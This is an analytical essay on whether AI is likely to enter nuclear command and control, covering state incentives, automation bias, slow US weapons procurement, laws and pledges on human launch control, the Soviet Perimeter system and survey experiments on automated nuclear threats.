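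China is the clearest example in the 2019 article. American officials worried most about a false warning of attack, while Chinese officials worried more about missing a real attack, because they doubted their own early-warning systems and feared a sudden American strike. China was investing heavily in AI decision support, partly to detect and answer such a strike sooner.

During the Cold War, the KGB developed a computer program called VRYAN to track the balance of forces and tell Soviet leaders when they would need to strike first to stop the United States gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to submit information that matched what the leaders already believed, so the program's results reinforced the leaders' fears. The Soviet Union also built Perimeter so that it could retaliate even if its leaders were killed. The Soviet nuclear bureaucracy had good reason to be careful,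 but it accepted both systems because it was more afraid of an American first strike than of the software.

In his 2026 article, Horowitz applies the argument to individual states. Senior American officials have sounded unenthusiastic about AI in core nuclear functions, perhaps partly because they are confident in their country's second strike. Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons could reflect its weakness in conventional forces, and vulnerable powers such as North Korea, or even Pakistan, might find automation more tempting. He adds that autocrats may distrust their own soldiers, so software that puts fewer people between the ruler and the weapons could appeal to them even if they do not fear a foreign attack.

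The evidence for this pattern is thin, because only nine states have nuclear weapons and they keep most of the relevant facts secret. Horowitz himself calls the link an empirical question for the years ahead. He also doubts that even a government afraid of a decapitating strike would fully automate its early warning, since militaries increasingly understand how algorithms fail. Confident states have also automated parts of their nuclear systems. According to the 2019 article, the United States automated the delivery of launch messages in 1968 and could reportedly retarget its entire missile arsenal in ten seconds. But those systems were mature and rule-based, and a person still started the process, so they are only weak evidence against the argument.

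If the argument is even roughly right, the skeptic cannot assume that nuclear organisations will always be equally cautious. The United States would be more cautious than North Korea, and any nuclear state would be less cautious during a crisis that made its forces look vulnerable. If a rival's AI seemed able to find a country's missile launchers, that country would have less confidence in its ability to launch a second strike and more reason to accept risky software in its own command system.

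### Swings between distrust and overconfidence

A single organisation's caution may also change over time. Horowitz describes three periods in the life of a technology. At first, people expect too much of it and stop looking for its errors. After disappointments or accidents, they trust it too little, even as it improves. With experience, their expectations come to match what it can do.

In flight-simulator experiments, people with a very good but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. They missed problems the aid did not report and followed its advice when their training and reliable instruments contradicted it. In 2003, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system, who had the final decision to fire, shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq after trusting incorrect signals from their automated radars. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green cite an Army finding that the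 Patriot community had a culture of "trusting the system without question."

Other people trust machines too little. The same article cites experiments in which people preferred human forecasters even after watching an algorithm do better, and lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after a mistake. Horowitz's historical example is the American Civil War, in which leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loaders even though breech-loading and repeating rifles were mature by 1861. Research suggests that their army fought less well as a result.

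The Patriot case counts against the skeptical view because it shows a military organisation trusting automation far too much. Air-defence crews differ from nuclear crews and use their equipment much more often. But nuclear crews could be more prone to this mistake in one respect, because they may serve for years without seeing their warning system face a real attack, so they have few chances to learn when it goes wrong.

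Horowitz's three periods are a conceptual model, and he acknowledges that some technologies skip the early burst of enthusiasm, so a nuclear organisation might begin with distrust, as the skeptic expects. He thinks slightly too much distrust could be useful in missile warning because it would help keep operators from deferring to the machine. But an organisation that rejects a good program may lose the one tool that would have exposed a false alarm in time. Slow adoption limits both the harm and the benefit from AI, which supports the claim that AI's effect is marginal more than it supports any claim that nuclear forces are safe.

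If AI improves slowly, Horowitz expects militaries to decide that it isn't ready. If it improves fast enough, it may become reliable before they depend on it. He worries most about the case in between, where enthusiasm for particular algorithms leads militaries to deploy them before researchers have solved serious safety problems.

### Orders from above

Enthusiasm can also come from political leaders. On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon, by then renamed the Department of War, issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation, and Secretary Pete Hegseth gave a speech about them on 12 January. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, describes an "AI-first" agenda to be pursued at wartime speed. The strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026) went to senior Pentagon leaders and the commanders of the combatant commands,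 including the head of Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces.

Hegseth targeted the procedures that slow adoption. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports him saying in the speech that the department now treats barriers such as test and evaluation as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". He counted among these barriers the authority to operate, which is the approval a system needs before people can use it on a military network. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that a Barrier Removal Board will meet monthly and can waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI, unless a statute imposes it.

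This changes the career risks for the colonel in the warning centre. Before January 2026, the main risk was approving a bad program. Now the board could ask a colonel who refuses a program to explain the delay. The exception for statutes protects only some nuclear safety rules. Congress wrote its policy on positive human actions into law, but the Personnel Reliability Program is based on a departmental manual. On paper, the board's power to waive rules could extend to those in such manuals, though that doesn't mean the board would use it on a nuclear safety rule.

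A skeptic would reply that orders like these affect office work long before they affect weapons, and the early results fit that expectation. The department's most visible product was GenAI.mil, which offers commercial-style generative AI to its three million personnel. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, mention plans to put commercial language models such as Grok on both classified and unclassified networks. They also report that Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, complained that the department had historically under-deployed AI. If the whole department was slow, its nuclear part was probably slower. It is also possible to support military AI without supporting automated launch. Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, who favours some military uses of language models, judges that the risks of reducing human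 involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

The reply is persuasive about which uses come first, but it doesn't show that the later ones will never come. Officers draft plans and briefings on classified networks, and a language model there could shape what a commander reads without review by a nuclear certification board. The Federation of American Scientists report also describes a conflict between the AI-first strategy and the value of delay, since slow human channels can give governments time to step back from a crisis. Posen's theory suggests that the pressure on those channels would be greatest when civilian leaders fear a war, because that is when they override cautious officers. A mistaken warning would also do the most harm then.

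## Old equipment and decades-long procurement

Skeptics also argue that new software can't spread easily through a command system whose computers, radios and aircraft are decades old, especially when each replacement takes decades. The United States publishes enough about its nuclear forces to check this argument against the dates when equipment entered service and was replaced.

The Minuteman III missile has been on alert for 55 years and the B-52H bomber in service for 64, according to *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces* (Davis, 2026), the April testimony of the general who commands both. *Statement of Dr. Robert Kadlec* (Kadlec, 2026), testimony from the Pentagon's assistant secretary for nuclear deterrence, describes Cold War systems operating decades beyond their intended service lives. Both men were asking Congress for money and had reason to emphasise decay, but the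 Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, also reports old equipment and late replacements.

| In service now | Age | Expected to last until | Replacement | Status of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III missile | 55 years on alert | Possibly 2050 | Sentinel | Fielding planned for the early 2030s |
| Ohio-class submarine | Class dates from the 1980s | Longer than planned, to cover the transition | Columbia class | In development; to serve through the 2080s |
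| B-52H bomber | 64 years | Beyond 2050 | None; new engines and radar will make it the B-52J | Present engines unsustainable after 2030 |
| E-4B command aircraft | Derives from a 1970s aircraft | Nearing the end of its service life | E-4C Survivable Airborne Operations Center (SAOC) | Contract awarded in April 2024 |
| E-6B command aircraft | First delivered in 1989 | Fiscal year 2038 | E-130J to relay orders to submarines; Looking Glass-Next for its other missions | Air Force announced an industry day for Looking Glass-Next in December 2025 |

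Two nuclear cruise missiles are also in development. The Air Force expects its new air-launched missile, the Long Range Standoff weapon (LRSO), to be ready for initial use by November 2030, and Kadlec promises a limited initial capability for a sea-launched missile in the early 2030s.

Sentinel has had the most trouble. The Air Force began the program in September 2016, and in January 2024 its costs passed a legal limit that forces the Pentagon to review a program before continuing it. The Pentagon kept Sentinel but withdrew its approval for full development, which the program office hopes to regain in December 2026. GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026) gives a cost estimate of at least $141 billion. It also warns that the Air Force may have to operate the Minuteman III through 2050, 14 years longer than planned and nearly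 80 years after the missile first went on alert.

The date of Sentinel's first flight can mislead on its own, because that flight has moved earlier while the first launch from a silo has slipped by about two years. In February 2026, GAO put the first flight in March 2028, and the Air Force had planned to launch it from a silo. By July, the Air Force planned to launch the first five missiles from an above-ground pad, starting in 2027, and to make the first silo launch between April and June 2030.

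Sentinel is a very large project, with more than 600 facilities to replace, but long schedules are normal. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that major American weapon programs take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, and GAO expects that figure to rise. The Pentagon has a faster route meant to produce results within five years, but 18 of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technologies, which then needed more time. A machine-learning system for nuclear warning could easily have the same problem.

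### The floppy disks

The best-known piece of old nuclear equipment is the Strategic Automated Command and Control System, which sends and receives emergency action messages. In 2016, GAO's *Information Technology* reported that it ran on an IBM Series/1, a 1970s computer, and used eight-inch floppy disks. The Pentagon said the system was 53 years old. In an email quoted by New Hampshire Public Radio (2016), a Pentagon spokeswoman said it remained in use because "it still works".

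The Pentagon planned to update the data storage, the terminals and some of the processors by the end of fiscal year 2017. The 2016 list of planned updates did not include the main computer. The Air Force said in 2019 that it had replaced the floppy disks with solid-state storage.

The case supports the skeptical view because nobody could run a modern AI model on a Series/1. But engineers replaced the storage without replacing the whole system, so a nuclear system that officially dates from 1963 can contain components from 2019. Future replacement parts might include machine learning.

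### One radio terminal, 2002 to 2026

The Family of Advanced Beyond Line-of-Sight Terminals (FAB-T) is a better test of procurement because its whole history is on record. These radio terminals will connect the president, senior commanders and command aircraft through satellites hardened against attack. Boeing won the contract in 2002, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force first planned to put the terminals on B-2 and B-52 bombers as well as command and reconnaissance aircraft, the magazine reported when Boeing delivered an early engineering model.

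By 2010 the program office had found that the remaining work would cost more than it had budgeted, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office. That August the military launched the first of the Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites that the terminals were meant to use. Boeing was still testing how the terminal's parts worked together, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the company expected to begin qualification tests in 2012. Meanwhile, the Air Force had started considering Raytheon as a second supplier. Raytheon said its design already met 80 per cent of the requirements, and in 2014 it received a $298 million production contract for 23 airborne and 61 ground terminals, according to the magazine's *FAB-T Cleared for Production*.

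Twelve years after the first contract, the Air Force had a new contractor but no terminals in regular production. The 84 terminals on order were only for ground and airborne command posts. The Air Force had postponed equipping the bombers, and SpaceNews reported that it wanted until June 2016 just to produce a strategy for doing so.

Testing and installation took up the following decade. Air Force testers conducted an operational assessment from December 2014 to May 2015, according to DOT&E. In March 2016, a test squadron tested two of the terminals with 13 others for four days in a nuclear command setting. DOT&E noted that year that the aircraft could receive their equipment only when they were due for maintenance, so the program bought antenna kits to match the depot schedule. Officials did not raise the initial production run from 53 terminals to all 84 until February 2019, according to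 DOT&E's *Family of Advanced Beyond Line-of-Sight Terminals (FAB-T)*. In 2021, DOT&E reported that operational testing was still in progress and advised the Air Force to verify that it had corrected the terminals' deficiencies.

In February 2024, the commander of Strategic Command told Congress that the FAB-T command-post terminals were "nearing fully-fielded status", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. Two years later, Davis listed FAB-T among the upgrades still under way on the E-4B. Boeing had won its FAB-T contract 24 years earlier, and the Space Force was already developing successors to the satellites that the terminals use.

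Boeing's contract came ten years before neural networks began to dominate image-recognition contests and twenty years before the release of ChatGPT. AI companies now release new leading models several times a year. If the best model changed only twice a year, it would change 24 times during a weapon program of average length. The operational assessment of FAB-T that ended in May 2015 lasted almost six months, long enough for a model chosen at the start to be out of date by the end.

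FAB-T may be an unusually bad case, but GAO's 12-year average suggests that even a well-run program would fall far behind. A nuclear program that specified an AI model at the outset would therefore either field an obsolete one or have to keep revising its design and repeating its tests. The skeptic therefore has good reason to doubt that the latest models will soon appear inside missiles, launch centres or nuclear radios.

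The comparison doesn't show how long a nuclear headquarters would need to adopt an analysis program. FAB-T was slow partly because it is hardware that technicians have to install in a handful of aircraft. A program that summarises intelligence needs a server and permission to run on a classified network. A model's commercial release date is also the wrong point of comparison, because a model on sale is not yet a tested military system.

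A long delay also does not mean that officials were being careful. Testing caused part of the FAB-T delay, but so did rising costs, a change of contractor and the maintenance schedules of old aircraft, none of which involved a judgment that the terminal was too dangerous. Better management could remove such delays without anyone deciding to accept more nuclear risk. These delays hold up even equipment that nearly everyone in this debate would want sooner, such as a more reliable link to the president.

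### Designs that will last until the 2080s

Critics can accept all these dates and draw the opposite conclusion. The United States is now replacing its nuclear forces, including submarines, land-based missiles, bomber weapons and NC3, and the new systems will stay in service for decades. At a symposium in August 2026, Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, called the effort "once-in-every-other-generation" (Salem 2026, *STRATCOM*). Kadlec expects the Columbia class and its Trident missiles to serve through the 2080s. If designers make a poor decision about automation this decade, slow procurement could leave crews with it for fifty years.

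The skeptic can reply that a system designed without AI will also stay that way for as long as the design lasts. Most of these programs began before language models attracted much attention. Kadlec describes the NC3 replacements, which include satellites and command aircraft, in terms of survivability, endurance and redundancy, and does not mention AI. This is only weak evidence that the designs leave AI out, since a short statement to Congress omits most technical details, but it is consistent with when the programs began.

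This reply is stronger for submarines than for Sentinel, whose design is still open. The Air Force revised the missile's operational requirements in 2025 and planned further reviews of requirements and functions for 2026. GAO reports that programmers had completed only about 18 per cent of the software by January 2026, and that engineers were still designing the launch silo and the launch control center. The Air Force will therefore decide how crews receive and check information while the Pentagon's leaders are pressing every part of the department to use AI.

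During the transition, the Air Force will have to operate two types of land-based missile at once for years, and in December 2025 it commissioned a study of how many people this would require. Davis says that ten critical nuclear career fields are only 80 per cent staffed on average. A command short of experienced people has a reason to want software that does some of their work. Kadlec calls the transition a "heightened risk period", which coincides with greater tension between the nuclear powers.

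Old equipment is also less of a constraint on a state whose forces are new. Davis reports that China has established new missile fields and is on course for at least 1,000 operational warheads by the end of the decade. A government that is still building much of its force has fewer fifty-year-old launch systems to work around. Its designers may still leave AI out, but that would be a policy choice, and the American figures are not evidence about that choice.

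### Equipment built to accept updates

Older nuclear equipment was hard to change, but some of the new equipment is meant to be easy to change. Davis says the design of the B-21 bomber will allow rapid integration of new technologies, software and weapons. Sentinel officials told GAO that the missile system would be modular, so that the Air Force could adapt it as threats and technology evolve. The cruise missile program is also using a modular design that would allow upgrades to some components. If these plans succeed, machine learning could be added in 2040 to a system fielded without it in 2032, without a new procurement program.

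Skeptics can point out that a modular design doesn't exempt new software from nuclear certification, which checks whether software connected with nuclear weapons is safe and reliable enough to use. Certification is already causing problems for conventional code. GAO reports that more of Sentinel's source code requires nuclear certification than the program had projected, one of several reasons officials rate its software as high risk. The amount of code written for Sentinel has hardly changed since late 2024 because the team went back to work on the requirements. On the LRSO cruise missile, contractors had delivered 12 of 14 software releases, but officials still considered certification a risk and expected to need until November 2026 to address it.

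Those examples make frequent updates to nuclear software look unlikely. If rule-based code for a cruise missile can stall at certification, a model that nobody can read line by line would probably stall for longer. The skeptic's argument is the stronger one for anything connected directly to a weapon.

However, the reply changes what the skeptic is relying on. A 1970s computer cannot run a large model but its modern replacement can, so the obstacle becomes a certification rule, which officials can rewrite, shorten or interpret generously. As the old machines go out of service, the argument from old equipment turns into the argument from cautious organisations and binding rules, so treating it as a separate reason for confidence in 2040 would count the same reason twice.

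### Planning software can change sooner

The most direct challenge concerns software that runs outside missiles and aircraft. Davis gives an example from his own command, which flies 64-year-old bombers but also trains airmen to write code. One graduate of the course built a single application to replace a large collection of outdated trackers for nuclear operations, saving more than 10,000 working hours a year. The command is upgrading its planning software with the Strategic Mission Planning and Execution System, which will combine several older tools into one that people can use together in real time. The command also uses machine learning to help detect intrusions into its networks.

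A skeptic would have some reason to dismiss the airman's application as office work, since it tracks information and Davis does not describe it as AI. Planning software is more important, but it also has to go through the procurement system. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that GAO's review of seven NC3 modernisation programs included the Mission Planning and Analysis System and FAB-T, and that deficiencies remained. Davis also promises that a human will always make the critical decisions.

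This is the weakest of the skeptic's replies, because the slow arrival of some planning software doesn't mean that all of it must arrive slowly. Once a command has a modern network and a shared planning tool, adding a program that drafts options or ranks targets is a much smaller job than fitting a radio to an aircraft. An officer could also use an approved general-purpose model elsewhere on a classified network and copy the result into a plan. A promise that humans will make the decisions doesn't cover the options that planners draft beforehand.

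Old hardware can even create demand for new software. Davis reports 410 active risks of parts wearing out or becoming unobtainable in the Minuteman III system. In fiscal year 2025, B-52 crews spent 13,800 hours taking parts from some aircraft to keep others flying. The Air Force has recovered unused components for the E-4B from a retired NASA 747. Software that predicts which part will fail next is most valuable to an organisation with equipment like this. Maintenance is a fairly safe first use of machine learning, but using it there would give nuclear units experience with the technology, and perhaps confidence in it, years before their new weapons arrived.

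### What old equipment holds back

Old equipment is a real barrier to AI at the end of the chain of command, where forces receive and carry out orders. Changing the launch system means modifying silos, submarines, aircraft, receivers and cryptographic equipment, then certifying the result. The US Air Force has just finished one upgrade to the communications terminals in its missile launch centres and is planning their replacement. This work would be slow even for a government that wanted AI to launch its missiles, at least if its arsenal were like the American one.

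The airborne command posts fall under the same constraint for now. There are only four E-4Bs, and each is unavailable for its mission while it is in a depot for an upgrade. Their replacements will have newer computers, so this protection will end, though that could be well into the 2030s. The voice conferences between officers and the president depend partly on the same aircraft and satellite links. This equipment limits how the participants talk to each other, but it doesn't prevent someone from using a language model to prepare the briefing.

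Parts of the missile warning system could change much sooner than the missiles that depend on it. Engineers cannot easily replace a sensor in orbit, but the satellites send their data to ground stations, where programmers can change how computers sort and combine it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the military periodically upgrades both the warning radars and the system that merges their data with the satellites'. The budget request for fiscal year 2026 included $3.5 billion for space-based missile warning and tracking, and assumed another $9.4 billion from separate legislation.

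Old hardware limits planning and the day-to-day management of forces the least. This work mostly involves documents, databases and maps, which staff can move to a new computer without changing the equipment in missile silos.

Old equipment in launch centres protects best against software that would fire a weapon by itself, which few people propose. It protects much less against a model that misreads an attack or leaves a safer option out of a plan, because that model would run on newer computers at a headquarters.

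## Rules that keep the launch decision with people

Skeptics expect the rules about who may launch nuclear weapons to remain after the old equipment is eventually retired. The United States has a statute on the subject, several governments have made pledges, and the UN General Assembly has adopted a resolution. Most of these are not legally binding, and they differ in what they protect.

### What Congress wrote

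In December 2024 the U.S. Congress included a section on AI and nuclear weapons in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2025. The section, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, has two parts. The first is a "sense of Congress", an opinion without legal force. In it, Congress welcomes AI as a way to strengthen early-warning networks and make planning more efficient, and calls for care to ensure AI does not make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

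In the second part, Congress states as policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", whether by affecting how weapons function, the checks that an order is genuine, or the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

This wording does not prohibit any particular system. Congress wrote "should" and attached no penalty, test, reporting duty or spending limit. A statement of policy tells officials what Congress expects and gives an objector inside the Pentagon something to cite, but it can't ensure that AI will strengthen human decision-making. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, claims in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it "ensures" this. The provision may also give little protection against the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements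 unless a statute imposes them, because a lawyer could argue that Section 1638 imposes none.

The human action that the section protects also comes late in the process, when the president's decision is carried out. Congress assumed that the president would make that decision. The section doesn't limit how much software may shape the warning or the options he sees.

Later defence acts have dealt mostly with military AI in general. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal 2026. They describe none that concerns nuclear launch, though they analyse only the most significant ones in detail. One provision requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days of waiving its directive on autonomous weapons. That directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require manual control,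 so a commander could satisfy it by deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

Another provision requires a standard assessment of the department's major AI systems, but only those with at least 500 users a year. A program that helped a few officers brief the president could have too few users to be covered.

### Pledges by governments

Britain and France have made the broadest promise, to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and advice. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review made a similar commitment about the president's decisions, but a new administration can replace the review.

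In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower agreement to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) treated this and Section 1638 as the same policy, although the agreement covers the decision and the statute covers its execution. India took a similar position to the Lima agreement in October 2026, when its delegate told a UN disarmament debate that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

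Donald Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement on CNBC the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". "SI" stands for superintelligence, the administration's name for AI. He added that SI should not be autonomous for major military actions.

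This goes further than Lima because it covers all military decisions, but "involved" is weaker than "control", and the evidence for it is one official's account in a television interview. Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin that day. The three reaffirmed that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) report in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that the leaders announced no arms-control commitments and set no date for the dialogue.

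| Text | What it keeps in human hands | Force |
|---|---|---|
| British and French policy | Actions critical to informing and executing the decision | National policy |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | Positive human actions in carrying out the president's decision | Statement of policy in a statute |
| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | Control and oversight of all NC3 systems | Recommendation to states |
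| India, October 2026 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Statement at the UN |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | Involvement in all military decisions by AI | An official's account of a meeting |

### The vote at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) is the broadest of these rules. In it, member states demanded human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, including those that use AI. They also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The Assembly cannot compel any state to comply.

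The Assembly adopted the text on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, six nuclear-armed states (France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) voted against, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, reports that all nuclear-weapon states opposed the resolution or abstained, which means China abstained.

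The vote is weak evidence that these governments want to keep the option of automated launch, because Britain and France rejected a text that cited their own promise of human control. The resolution also asked governments to tell international forums how they keep that control, and it repeatedly presented human control as a temporary measure until nuclear disarmament.

The United States objected more generally, warning that a companion resolution on military AI could lead to "a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Russia, Israel and North Korea also voted against the companion text. Britain and France did not, so they were probably objecting to the nuclear resolution in particular. The nuclear powers apparently prefer promises that nobody else supervises. Such promises can still be sincere, but outsiders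 cannot check them.

### Would leaders give the decision away?

Singer argues that leaders will not let a machine make their gravest decision, and his argument does not depend on any of these texts. If he is right, the weak wording of the rules hardly matters, because the people they restrain do not want to break them.

China looks like a good example. Analysts commonly say that launch authority is reserved for Xi, who chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. China does not publish its launch procedure, so outsiders cannot confirm the details. But a leader who would not let a general launch without his approval has little obvious reason to let a computer program do so.

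Leaders have delegated launch authority before, though to people, which complicates the argument. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) note in *Out of the Loop* that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did so in various circumstances. Delegation addresses the risk that an enemy might prevent retaliation by killing the only person who can order it. That risk grows as a government reserves the decision more strictly for its leader. China's arrangement is therefore evidence against careless delegation, but it also creates the problem that led the Soviet Union to automate part of its command system.

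### Perimeter

The Soviet system was Perimeter, which Western writers often call Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz describe the following sequence:

1. Someone turned the system on.
2. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear explosion.
3. If they detected one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the Soviet leadership.
4. If the link was dead, the system assumed that the leaders were too, and transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

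The official still had to act, so Perimeter met the requirement for positive human action. The system determined only when authority passed to him. He would have had little basis for refusing, with sensors indicating a nuclear explosion and nobody above him to ask. It is debatable whether this counts as what the Lima statement calls "human control over the decision". The leaders arguably made a conditional decision when they turned the system on.

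The conditions limited the chance of a mistake because several things had to go wrong at once, but in a war they easily could. If an enemy cut the leadership's communications with conventional weapons, only the sensors and the official would be left to prevent a mistaken launch.

Austin Long argues that a system like Perimeter would suit a leader who fears a first strike and trusts no successor, which helps to explain its design. A leader can protect the ability to retaliate by giving a deputy the power to order it, but that deputy may become a rival. The Soviet Communist Party chose a new leader only after the old one had died or fallen from power, so there was no designated heir. Perimeter transferred authority only when the leaders appeared to be dead, so nobody below them had a standing power to launch.

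It may also have reduced the pressure to fire early, because Soviet leaders could count on retaliation even if they died. If so, partial automation made a mistaken war less likely. This is plausible, but no publicly known crisis has tested it.

Perimeter's current status is uncertain. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* in 2011 that it existed and was on duty. Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, alluded to Dead Hand in July 2025 during a public quarrel with Trump. These remarks suggest that Russia wants others to think the system still works, but they don't show how often it is on or whether engineers have added machine learning to it.

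Two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have proposed a similar system for the United States. They argue that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles may leave a president too little time to respond. Schwartz and Horowitz find very few scholars who advocate automating nuclear use. Still, Soviet leaders built Perimeter because they decided that partial automation served their interests, and Singer's argument gives no reason to think this could not happen again.

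### Do automated threats work better?

A government might also automate launch to frighten an opponent. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out could be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear standoffs to a game of chicken between two drivers. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. An automated launcher might have the same effect, because a computer will follow its instructions regardless of the consequences, unless its programmers make it consider them.

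Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the first version, Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces but does not mention nuclear weapons. Participants then read a version with an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces.

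In the human version of the threat, Putin would make the final decision. In the automated version, an AI system would launch as soon as Russian early warning detected the forbidden action. Western intelligence agencies had confirmed that this system was on. Respondents in the public samples saw one version, chosen at random, and the members of Parliament saw both in random order. All of them estimated the chance of nuclear use and said how much they would support crossing Putin's red line.

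The second and third experiments left out a sentence from the first stressing that a computer rather than Putin would have the final say, because it might have exaggerated the difference between the two threats. The table compares the automated threat with the human one.

| Participants | Date | Perceived chance of nuclear use | Willingness to cross the red line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | 20% strongly opposed crossing it, against 10.9% |
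| About 1,060 members of the public | February 2024 | Higher | No statistically significant difference |
| 117 members of Parliament | October 2024 | 0.56 points higher, not statistically significant | About 9 points fewer would support crossing it |

An explicit threat had a more consistent effect than automation. In the first experiment, the share of participants who thought nuclear use more likely than not rose from 35% after the vague warning to 56% after an explicit threat. Support for crossing the red line fell from 54% to 45%.

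The politicians are the most relevant group because they are closest to real decisions, and they did not find the automated threat more credible. They put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5% under the human threat and 39.1% under the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) nevertheless write in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that automation made Moscow's threats more credible, a claim that fits the public samples' answers better than the politicians'.

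However, the politicians were somewhat more willing to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain about what a computer would do, or thought an unprecedented automated threat would be an easier excuse for retreating. The difference was nine percentage points, or about ten people in a sample of 117. On a seven-point scale, where higher numbers meant more opposition to crossing the red line, the average rose only from 2.8 to 3.0.

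Schwartz and Horowitz conclude from the politicians' answers on credibility that the incentives to automate are "somewhat limited". That seems right. The experiments measured how people respond to an automated threat, but a leader considering one would also have to accept the danger of losing control. In the first experiment, the public rated the chance of an accidental launch more than 13 points higher with automation. The politicians saw no significant difference.

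Participants in the experiments also learned from intelligence agencies that the launcher was on, whereas a real government would have to prove this to its opponent. Herbert Lin's doubts about verifying arms control apply to that proof too. A leader might therefore prefer to claim that he had automated his forces while secretly keeping the decision. If the bluff worked, he would gain the advantage without the risk of an accidental launch, and Singer's prediction about leaders would still be correct.

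The experiments are a smaller problem for the skeptical view than Perimeter is. They give some evidence that automation could help a government coerce its enemies, but not enough to show that a leader would accept the danger. Soviet leaders took the need for Perimeter seriously enough to build it.

### A person decides, but software shapes the picture

The main objection to the third premise is that a person can keep the launch decision while software determines what that person knows. The UN resolution warns of this danger, citing "induced distortions in decision-making environments". Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that American early warning already uses semi-automated technology, and that AI could improve how it processes, verifies and presents information. In Section 1638, Congress encouraged the use of AI in early warning alongside its policy on human action.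 Using software only to prepare a briefing would comply fully with most of the pledges.

A person protects against bad software only if they question its output. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it enough, explains the flight-simulator results and the Patriot shootings. It could also lead an officer to believe a false missile warning that Stanislav Petrov would have questioned.

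Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied this tendency in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) by giving 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task, with advice from a person or an AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people with a little more knowledge and levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were not missile-warning officers and faced no danger, so the size of the effect may differ in real warning crews. But the pattern suggests that a short introductory course could make crews trust the software too much, and that they would need much more training to judge it well.

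This matters even when the software is good, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an old warning system produces ten serious false alarms over some period. Officers catch nine, and one reaches the president as a credible attack. A new system produces only two over the same period, but officers have come to trust it and catch, on average, one in four. An average of 1.5 false alarms (2 × 0.75) then reach the president, more than under the old system, even though the new one produces one-fifth as many.

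In this example, officers now miss 75% of errors instead of 10%, so the software makes the warning system safer only if it produces fewer than one false alarm for every 7.5 from the old system. If the officers stayed as alert as before, any reduction in false alarms would help. Testing the software alone will therefore give the wrong answer about whether the whole system is safer.

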